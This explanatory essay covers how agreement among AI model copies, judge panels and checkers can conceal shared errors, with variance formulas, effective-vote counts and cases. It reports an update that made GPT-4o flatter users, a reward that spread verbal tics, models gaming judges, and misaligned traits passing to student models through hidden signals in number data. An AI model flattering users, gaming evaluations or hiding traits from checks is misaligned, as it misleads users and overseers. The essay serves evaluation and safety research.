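# When Agreement Between AI Models Hides a Shared Fault

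## What is compared, and what does it mean for all copies to shift together?

Developers and users of AI language models often check an answer by asking the same model again, asking other models, or comparing a new version with an old one. They take agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Suppose a shop runs five copies of an AI assistant and asks each how many days a customer has to return a purchase. The shop's policy allows 30 days, and all five copies answer 30. The shop then updates all five copies, but the update's training data contained an outdated policy, and now they all answer 14. Comparing the five answers with each other shows no disagreement before or after the update.

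An *instance* is one running copy of a model, or one sampled answer from it. A *cross-instance consistency check* is any test that compares the outputs of several instances, agents, models or versions and flags disagreement. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book on human judgement, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a shooting range to show what such a comparison can miss. Teams of five friends each share one rifle, and each friend fires one shot. One team's shots land in a tight cluster well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots scatter widely around the centre. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, anyone can still see how scattered the shots are, but nobody can tell the team with the bent sight from a team that hit the middle. Comparing five copies of an assistant likewise shows how much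 their answers differ, but not whether they all share the same error.

The scatter has more than one source. *Random noise* is the variation between one model's answers to the same question, which arises because language models usually choose each next word by a weighted random draw. An *instance-specific error* is the part of an error that differs from one compared output to the next. It includes random noise and lasting differences, such as when one copy of the assistant still uses last year's price list. A *common-mode error* is the part that all the compared outputs share.

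*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examines how shared errors affect panels of judges, which are language models that score the outputs of other models. Errors peculiar to one judge make the panel disagree, and they tend to cancel when the scores are averaged. The common-mode error, which all the judges share, remains in the average. It also leaves the disagreement unchanged, because Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement by how far each judge's score lies from the panel's average, and a shared error shifts every score and the average by the same amount. The judges can therefore nearly agree while their average is badly off, or disagree widely while it is sound.

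The term comes from engineering. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, describes two or more systems or components failing in the same way because of a single event or cause. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) adds that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. Software engineers encountered this problem early in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will not coincide. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested that hope experimentally and found that separately written programs can fail together.

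A *common-mode change* moves everything under comparison in the same direction. The change can be an improvement. If the shop really had cut its return period to 14 days, the same update would have been a correction, and comparing the five copies would have given the same result.

### The kinds of comparison

| Comparison | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one model | Model, instructions, question | The random draw of words |
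| Logically related questions | Model, usually its instructions | The question, in a way that fixes how the answers must relate |
| Several agents | The task, often also the model, documents and tools | Role, instructions, earlier steps |
| Models from different developers | The question and any documents supplied with it | Weights, developer, part of the training |
| New version against a reference model | The question, and the reference itself | Whatever the update altered |

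The best-known use of repeated samples is *self-consistency*, a method for getting better answers that Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompt a model to write out its reasoning, sample many solutions to the same problem (40 in their main experiments), and take the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on the hypothesis that sound lines of reasoning converge on one answer while faulty ones scatter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that even if a model has only a 30% chance of reasoning correctly, the right answer can win the vote when the wrong answers spread over many values. But if the model produces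 one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, extra samples make that wrong answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues call their method a "self-ensemble" and all the votes come from a model with the same weights.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used repeated sampling to detect made-up statements. The method relies on facts that a model learned well tending to recur across samples, while inventions tend to vary. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, then drew 20 more passages from each prompt with more randomness in the choice of words. They scored each sentence of the original by how poorly the further passages supported it. In one variant, a language model judges whether each passage supports the sentence, and the score is the share of "no" answers. Human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, and the method identified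 them better than baselines that used the model's own word probabilities. However, it misses an invention that recurs in every sample. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, conclude that methods of this type struggle with subtle factual errors and depend heavily on the variety of prompts and the sampling method.

Asking a model related questions can reveal faults that repeating one question does not. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "self-consistency" more broadly than Wang and colleagues, to mean any relation that ought to hold between a model's answers to related inputs. Their main example is flattery, where a model leans towards whatever the user professes to believe. Its answers may look sensible in each conversation, and the fault appears only when someone compares two conversations that differ only in the professed belief.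 They also warn that a model can pass a consistency test by giving answers too cautious to commit to anything. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests models against their own later judgement by having them generate material and then evaluate it. Over 3,951 such comparisons, agreement varied systematically with the model and the type of test.

As a safeguard, systems often compare the judgments of several *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools, before a risky step such as taking a database copy out of service. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) examines a rule under which three of five reviewing agents must approve. If three reviewers read the same outdated monitoring data, that one fault is enough to decide the vote. The paper states that "Agent identity is not a failure boundary", meaning that separate agents can fail together. Its proofs and simulations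 show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

Models from different developers are more varied and share errors less often, but they still share some. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and on none of 530 mathematics problems. (The paper counts only four of the six as genuine shared errors.) On one of the six, all four models set up a phase of acceleration in the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key gives 3,536. Comparing the four models could not have flagged this. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the term *false agreement* for two checkers accepting the same false claim, which agreement alone cannot distinguish from two correct verdicts.

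The last comparison is between a new version and a *reference model*, a fixed earlier or separate model. Developers already use reference models in training, and Pres and colleagues note that a standard objective keeps the new model close to the reference. Comparing the two could also expose the shop's faulty update if the shop kept an old copy and asked both versions about returns. It would miss a fault that was already in the old copy.

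### What the copies share

Copies of one model share its weights, the numbers that training produced. In most deployments they also share tools, documents, the software that runs the model, and a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Models with different weights can still share the training data and reward signals that shaped those weights. Reward signals are the scores that training pushes a model to raise. Afrin and Shihab observe that judges with related data, architectures and preference signals can share errors.

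He and Yu give examples at several of these levels. Three copies of one model can share a bug in the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. Three different models can read the same corrupted data stream. Two data services that look independent can query the same database. One model that consults two separate sources is better protected against a bad source than three models that all consult the same one, but it has no protection against a fault in the model itself.

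A fault in something the copies share, such as their weights, prompt or training data, normally shows only in a comparison that varies that thing. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o after users grew frustrated with its flattery, a case that Pres and colleagues mention. Comparing that version with another copy of itself would have been a poor way to detect the flattery. Asking a model logically related questions is a partial exception. This test changes none of the shared items but can still expose a fault in them, because it checks the answers against logic instead of against a second model.

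### Checking answers that nobody can verify

Consistency checks were originally attractive because they can expose errors in answers that people cannot verify. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies them to chess engines stronger than any human player, forecasts of future events, and legal decisions on which people disagree. A person checks whether the inputs are related in a certain way, and whether the model's answers are related as the true answers must be, whatever those are. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If a model breaks such a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the violation does not reveal which.

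Fluri and colleagues found violations in all three fields. Rotating or mirroring a chess position, where this makes no difference to the game, changed the winning chances estimated by the engine Leela Chess Zero by up to 69%. GPT-4's forecasts shifted strongly (by more than 0.2 in probability) between paraphrases of the same question in 12.5% of cases. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but granted it when the suspect's record was made worse. The researchers also asked the identical forecasting question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

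Those models are old, but *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested twelve newer ones, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, on related questions about dates, places and kinship, and found that they were not self-consistent.

The test can prove an error by finding a single contradiction, but no number of clean results proves that the answers are correct. As Fluri and colleagues write, "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". After its update, the shop's assistant may state that the limit is 14 days, accept a return on day 10 and refuse one on day 20. These answers are consistent, but two of the three are wrong under the shop's real policy. Gorbett and colleagues extend contradiction checks to two models at once, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, but this check also misses coherent errors.

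### Two reasons for a clean result

A comparison may find no disagreements either because its prompts never bring out the faulty behaviour or because every compared output shows it. The shop's test suite might contain no questions about returns, or it might contain fifty, and all five copies might answer 14 every time.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) separates the same two cases for AI agents that write a program together with its tests. If the agent misreads the specification, the program and tests share the misreading, so the tests pass. If the agent reads it correctly but tests only part of the behaviour, the tests also pass, and keep passing when a later change breaks the rest. Having a second agent write the tests reduces the shared misreading only if that agent does not pick it up from the first agent's code, notes or tests.

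Better prompts solve the first problem. Fluri and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find chess positions that maximized inconsistency, instead of choosing positions at random. Severe failures, in which evaluations differed by more than 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.01% to 0.09% of positions, while discrepancies above 0.05 became less common. In their legal tests, rewording a random fact in a human rights case seldom changed the model's decision, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of "no violation".

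Such a search does not help when all five assistants have the same wrong policy, because better questions about returns only produce the same answer, 14, more often. The shop needs something the update did not change, such as a model from before the update or an *anchor*, an item whose correct answer someone established independently of the models. The return period printed in the shop's terms of sale could serve as an anchor.

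## What can disagreement between instances show?

The shop's five assistants agreed perfectly both when their answer was right and when it was wrong. In practice, copies and judges usually differ a little, and the size of those differences might give some warning of a shared fault. A few lines of algebra show which faults change the amount of disagreement.

### The shared part and the specific part of an error

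Suppose J judges each score the same answer. Write judge i's score as

rᵢ = q + c + uᵢ

where q is the answer's true quality, c is the error that all the judges share on this answer, and uᵢ is judge i's own error. Say an answer deserves 6 out of 10, every judge adds 1.5 points because the answer is long, and the third judge's own error is −0.5. The third judge's score is then 7.

The derivation assumes that c and the judges' own errors average zero over many answers and are independent of one another. It also assumes that every judge's own errors have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean).

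Averaging the J scores gives q + c + ū, where ū is the mean of the judges' own errors, so the average is wrong by c + ū. Variances of independent quantities add, and averaging J independent errors divides their variance by J. Therefore

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

For disagreement, take the average squared distance of the scores from the panel's average, as Afrin and Shihab do. Subtracting the panel's average from judge i's score leaves uᵢ − ū, because q and c occur in both and cancel. The average of (uᵢ − ū)² over the panel equals the average of uᵢ² minus ū². The expected value of the first is Var(u) and of the second Var(u)/J, which gives

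expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

The shared error c appears in the first formula but not in the second. For five judges with Var(u) = 0.16 and Var(c) = 0.09, the average's error variance is 0.09 + 0.032 = 0.122, and the expected disagreement is 0.128. If new training data raises Var(c) to 0.36 for all five, the average's error variance more than triples, to 0.392, while the expected disagreement stays at 0.128. Adding judges with the same shared error would barely help. With 50 judges, the error variance would still be 0.363.

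A panel that disagrees more can also be more accurate. Five judges with Var(c) = 0.01 and Var(u) = 0.50 have an expected disagreement of 0.4, about three times as much as before, but their average has an error variance of only 0.11.

These formulas describe averages over many answers. For a single question, the squared error of the group's average exactly equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity in 1994, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to groups of AI forecasters. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it by writing each member's error as the average's error plus the member's distance from the average. Squaring produces a cross term, which vanishes because the distances from an average sum to zero.

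In the shop example, disagreement can stay the same while accuracy gets much worse. If the five copies answer 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 days when the truth is 30, their average squared error is 2, their disagreement is 2, and their average answer is exactly right. After the faulty update they answer 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16. Their disagreement is still 2, but their average squared error is now 258, and their average answer is off by 16 days, a squared error of 256. Disagreement measures only how much averaging the answers reduces the squared error, a reduction of 2 in both cases.

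Disagreement is still useful for finding doubtful cases. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two language-model judges and human annotators marked the same answers. Where the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the humans disagreed with each other 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as where the judges agreed. However, the judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so sending only disputed answers to a person would leave those errors uncorrected. One recurring error was rejecting a valid answer that differed from the expected one. Individual judges rejected 25–29% of such answers, compared with about 5% of those that the annotators labelled simply correct.

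### Why scores alone cannot reveal the shared error

One might try to recover c by some cleverer calculation than disagreement. Afrin and Shihab proved in August 2026 that no calculation on the scores alone can do it, and the proof takes a few lines. Choose any amount h, which may differ from one answer to the next as long as it averages zero. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error. Each judge's score becomes

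(q + h) + (c − h) + uᵢ = q + c + uᵢ,

which is the score the judge gave before. If no score has changed, then neither has anything computed from the scores, including their average, their disagreement and the correlations between judges. Yet the shared error is now different. The same scores fit both accounts, and nothing in them favours one.

Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or a fault that all five judges share may have raised its score from 5. This ambiguity remains with any number of judges and answers, so collecting more scores of the same kind does not resolve it. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a checker needs either an anchor from outside the panel or a further assumption about how the errors behave. Pairs of claims of which exactly one is true provide one such assumption and make it possible to prove that some shared error exists.

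Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, assume instead that judges respond to both true quality and other shared influences, such as answer length, and that the strength of these responses differs between judges. These differences leave a pattern in how the scores vary together, which their method uses to separate the influences. By default, the method treats the influence behind the strongest shared variation as quality. Where that is doubtful, it can use a small set of human-rated answers to identify quality instead. On all six scoring datasets they tried, the method had a lower error than majority voting, simple averaging and two statistical alternatives, with up to 26.8% less error than majority voting.

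The assumption matters, though. Their proof for continuous scores requires quality and the other influences to affect the judges' scores in clearly different patterns, so it doesn't cover a fault that raises every judge's score exactly as better quality would. If a shared fine-tune made all the judges strongly favor flattery, the default rule might well treat flattery as quality. Afrin and Shihab also tested CARE with five judges choosing among candidate solutions to school mathematics problems. They found no clear difference between CARE and the plain average in how often the chosen solution was right.

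An imperfect anchor can make a panel's shared error look larger than it is. Suppose a team treats a stronger judge's scores as the truth and measures the panel's errors against them. Every random mistake by the stronger judge then affects all the panel members' measured errors at once. Afrin and Shihab show that this looks exactly like a shared error. For example, if the stronger judge's mistakes have a variance of 0.05, the five-judge panel above would seem to have an error variance of 0.172 instead of 0.122, with its disagreement unchanged.

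### When only some of the copies change

So far we have assumed that the fault affects every judge. Often it affects only some of them, because a company updates its servers in stages or only some agents read a corrupted document. Suppose a fraction f of the instances shift by an amount d and the rest do not change.

The average of the whole group then moves by f × d. The shifted instances end up (1 − f) × d away from the new average on account of the shift, and the others end up f × d away on the opposite side. Weighting the squares of these distances by the size of each group gives

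f × (1 − f)² × d² + (1 − f) × f² × d² = f(1 − f)d².

The variance across instances grows by this amount, provided that whether an instance shifts is unrelated to its own errors. Afrin and Shihab's general formula for disagreement includes the same quantity as a term for lasting differences in level between judges.

Suppose the shop runs ten copies, all of which answer 30 days before the update and 14 after it, so that d is −16.

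| Copies updated | Average answer | Variance across copies | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 28.4 | 23.04 | 30 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 53.76 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 | 64 | Tie |
| 7 | 18.8 | 53.76 | 14 |
| 9 | 15.6 | 23.04 | 14 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The variance between copies rises until half of them have the update, then falls back to zero as the fault spreads to the rest. A team that compares copies halfway through a staged update has a good chance of noticing the fault, but will find nothing by the same comparison if it waits until the update is complete.

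The table is also symmetrical. One faulty copy among nine healthy ones produces the same variance as one healthy copy among nine faulty ones, since f(1 − f) is 0.09 in both cases. The amount of disagreement therefore does not show which group changed. People usually take the majority answer, which works while fewer than half the copies have changed. Once more than half have changed, the majority answer is the faulty one, and a rule that flags outliers will flag the healthy copies. If the shop's software automatically restarts or replaces any copy that disagrees with the rest, it will then remove the last copies that still give the real policy.

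This has happened with physical sensors. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 on a test flight crashed off the coast of France, killing all seven people on board. Water had frozen inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft's computers followed a rule of rejecting any sensor that deviated significantly from the other two. The two frozen sensors gave similar readings, so the computers rejected the only one that worked, and the protection against stalling did not respond correctly. (The crew had also chosen to test that protection at a dangerously low altitude.)

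Groups of judges with correlated errors can also be large enough to swing a vote in ordinary AI evaluation, without any tampering. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each, pick the better of two responses. On one dataset, the majority was wrong for 319 pairs of responses. Removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of those majorities. On a second dataset, the same step corrected 97 of 523. These counts do not establish how common the problem is elsewhere.

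A fault that affects every instance can still be visible if it affects them differently. Suppose five judges all start to overrate long answers, by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 points. The panel's average is now 0.6 points too high, and the variance across the judges grows by 0.08, which is the variance of those five amounts. This increase is a sign that something has changed, but it understates the problem, because the squared error of the average has grown by 0.36. If all five had overrated long answers by 0.6 points, the average would be just as wrong, but the disagreement would not have grown.

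The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, examined a flight on which blocked drain holes kept water inside the probes that measure airspeed. All three airspeed systems gave false readings, but at different times during the take-off and climb. The crew did not notice, but the aircraft's systems detected the problem. The autopilot disconnected and an alert showed that the airspeed sources disagreed, although other messages initially pushed that alert off the screen.

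### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

The formulas above also yield a convenient way to express how much a shared error costs. A panel's *effective number of votes* is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 for samples whose members resemble one another:

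effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Here ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. In the notation above, ρ is the shared portion of a judge's error variance, Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)).

Let V be one judge's total error variance. The shared part is ρV and the judge's own part is (1 − ρ)V, so the average of J judges has an error variance of ρV + (1 − ρ)V/J, which simplifies to V × (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. A panel of n independent judges would have an error variance of V/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula for the effective number of votes.

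In the five-judge example, Var(c) = 0.09 and Var(u) = 0.16 give a correlation ρ of 0.36 and about 2.05 effective votes. Raising Var(c) to 0.36 increases the correlation to 0.69 and reduces the effective votes to 1.33. Hossain and colleagues prove that the effective number approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.36, no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.8 independent judges.

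Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out a more extreme case, in which twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging does reduce their random noise, to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's scores therefore vary much less from one occasion to the next but are nearly as biased as one judge's, and a user could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

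One limit of the formula is that it counts only shared errors that vary from answer to answer. If an update makes every judge add two points to every answer's score, neither the correlation between their errors nor the effective number of votes changes. Arbuzov's model therefore keeps this constant error separate, and averaging does not reduce it.

The formula also assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated. Kohli checked this with a second calculation that doesn't need the assumption, and the results nearly matched for that panel of nine judges. The assumption fails when the errors are concentrated in a subgroup. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key on up to 20% of 2,000 pairs of responses so that wrong majorities depended on judges who were swayed by the order of the two responses. As the altered share rose to 20%, the correlation between the judges' votes fell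 from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. By this measure the panel had become more independent, but among the response pairs on which at least three-quarters of the judges agreed, the share with a correct majority fell to 79%.

More effective votes do not guarantee more correct verdicts either. In another of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the majority vote of three accurate judges, with 1.41 effective votes, was right on 93.3% of pairs, while that of eleven mixed judges, with 3.83 effective votes, was right on 91.5%. The formula describes how fast errors average out, and accurate judges make fewer errors to begin with. Finally, computing ρ for errors requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. Hossain and colleagues determined this using examples with trusted labels, which again came from outside the panel.

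### What does a second checker catch?

Many checks produce a verdict instead of a score: a checker accepts a claim or rejects it. Gorbett and colleagues give the matching formula for two checkers. Consider only claims that are false. Let p₁ be the share of them that the first checker wrongly accepts, p₂ the share that the second wrongly accepts, and ρ the correlation between these two kinds of error. The rate of false agreement, in which both accept the same false claim, is

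p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If we score each checker 1 for wrongly accepting a false claim and 0 otherwise, the covariance of the two scores is the rate at which both are 1, minus p₁p₂. The correlation is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which for 0/1 scores are the two square roots in the formula. Solving for the rate at which both are 1 gives the formula.

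The two error rates limit the overlap even when the correlation is unknown. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, since a checker cannot share more errors than it makes. It must also be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or at least zero when that value is negative. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and a better one accepts 5%, the bounds allow both to accept anywhere from 0% to 5% of the same false claims. Independent errors would produce 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 3.1%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better checker wrongly accepts 50. The weaker checker also accepts about 31 of those, so disagreement exposes only the remaining 19, or about 38% of the better checker's errors. If the two checkers' errors were independent, disagreement would expose 90%.

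With these error rates, the largest possible correlation is 0.69, so a correlation of 0.4 is stronger than it may sound. At 0.69, the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so comparing them exposes none of the better one's errors. Because the maximum depends on the two error rates, Gorbett and colleagues also report correlation as a fraction of that maximum, which is 58% in this example.

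A less correlated checker can still increase false agreement if it makes more errors. Suppose the shop replaces the 10% checker with one that has a correlation of only 0.3 with the better checker but accepts 20% of false claims. The second term of the formula stays at 2.6%, because the larger spread of the new checker's errors cancels the lower correlation. The first term doubles to 1%, so false agreement rises from 3.1% to 3.6%. The correlations between real models have to be measured.

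The formula works for two checkers but does not extend to three. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that in a group of three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the *co-failure rate*, the share of items on which every model is wrong. Suppose three checkers each accept 100 of 1,000 false claims, and each pair shares 30 of those errors. If the 30 are the same claims for every pair, all three checkers accept those 30 together. If each pair shares a different 30, every false claim is rejected by at least one checker. Error rates and correlations are the same in both cases, so users must count the joint failures directly, on claims known to be false, to find out which kind of group they have.

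## What makes every copy change at once?

The formulas above take a shared error as given. Developers and researchers have documented five ways one cause can reach every copy of a model: a reward in training, an update sent to all users, training data written by another model, training documents collected from the web, and the instructions or software around the model. Rewards, updates and system prompts have caused faults in products in use. The evidence for the two kinds of training data comes from experiments in which researchers planted the fault.

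### A reward that spread beyond its target

Over several generations, OpenAI's GPT-5 models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. OpenAI first measured it in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the model's answers asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

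The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

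The prompt explained only part of this, so OpenAI looked at *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model writes answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. For each task, OpenAI compared answers with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words.

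That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the creatures also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions of them with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. It attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers in *fine-tuning*, further training in which a model learns to imitate examples, and this makes goblins even more likely. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words.

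The parallel rise fits this account but does not prove it, because something else in the same training might have raised both rates. Training a second model without the Nerdy reward would have tested the account more directly.

Comparing copies of GPT-5.5 with each other would not have exposed the habit, since they all had it. Comparing personalities located the cause because the reward had acted on only one personality, which still showed the habit far more than the others. But that comparison would have been a poor way to notice the habit growing. Suppose Nerdy answers contain 80 goblins per 10,000, other answers contain one, and further training doubles both. The ratio is still 80 to 1, so only a comparison with an earlier version shows the increase.

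GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5. The new model had started training before anyone found the cause. A comparison with GPT-5.4 would have shown only the latest part of an increase that went back at least to GPT-5.1.

OpenAI learned of the goblins from users and employees, not from a falling test score or a jump in a training metric. Employees noticed them as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already learned the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress it.

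### An update that users liked

A year earlier, rewards had helped produce a more serious shared fault in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately could not have revealed a fault that appeared only when they were combined.

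OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, and the results conflicted. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch specifically measured flattery. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly mentioned flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

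Comparing copies of the updated model with each other would not have revealed the fault. OpenAI's A/B test compared the new version with the old one and found a difference, but OpenAI took it for an improvement. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test. A comparison with a reference model can therefore fail when the measure shares a weakness with the reward. Scoring both versions directly on flattery would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

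OpenAI discovered the problem through two days of monitoring after the launch, including feedback from users. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, since a new prompt reaches every copy without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Traits that pass through another model's output

The goblins were visible in the fine-tuning data, which could be filtered for them. But *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

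The main experiment starts with two copies of one model. A system prompt tells one copy, the teacher, that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard every reply that does not match a strict number format. They fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists. The student sees neither the owl prompt nor the word "owl". They then ask the student, in many wordings, what its favourite animal is.

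When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

Models can pass on misbehaviour this way too. A student trained on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect hidden traits in the data by asking language models to classify it and by reading many examples themselves, but neither method was reliable.

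The hidden signal's effect depended strongly on which models the teacher and student were based on. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved set of weights. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describes the requirement as "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

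Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain this. If teacher and student begin from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let the student have the starting weights θ, and let the teacher have the weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave it its trait. On some input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights around θ. Training the student to reduce half the squared difference, with step size η, changes its weights by

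ηJᵀJΔ.

To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its dot product with Δ:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. The argument fails for a student that starts from other weights, because its J is different and the difference between its outputs and the teacher's is no longer JΔ. The result covers a single small step and does not establish how strong the trait will become.

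*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers further evidence that much of the signal is specific to one model. A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that pushes the model towards a trait when researchers add it. For ten traits, adding the matching vector made text from a biased model easier to predict. The improvement was most reliable when the text and the vector came from the same model, and weaker when they came from different models.

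Later work did find some transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) prompted a Qwen2.5 model to love cats, had it write one million number sequences, and trained two students on them. The Qwen student then named the cat as its favourite animal in 57–80% of answers, depending on the training settings. A student based on Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. The researchers ran each setting only once at this scale, but two runs per student on a smaller set of the same data showed a similar gap.

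Transfer also depends on how developers train the student. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3% of the time. A student trained with a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that tightly restricts changes to each weight matrix, did so 87% of the time. Such restrictions are a standard way to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much, so developers might have expected the opposite result.

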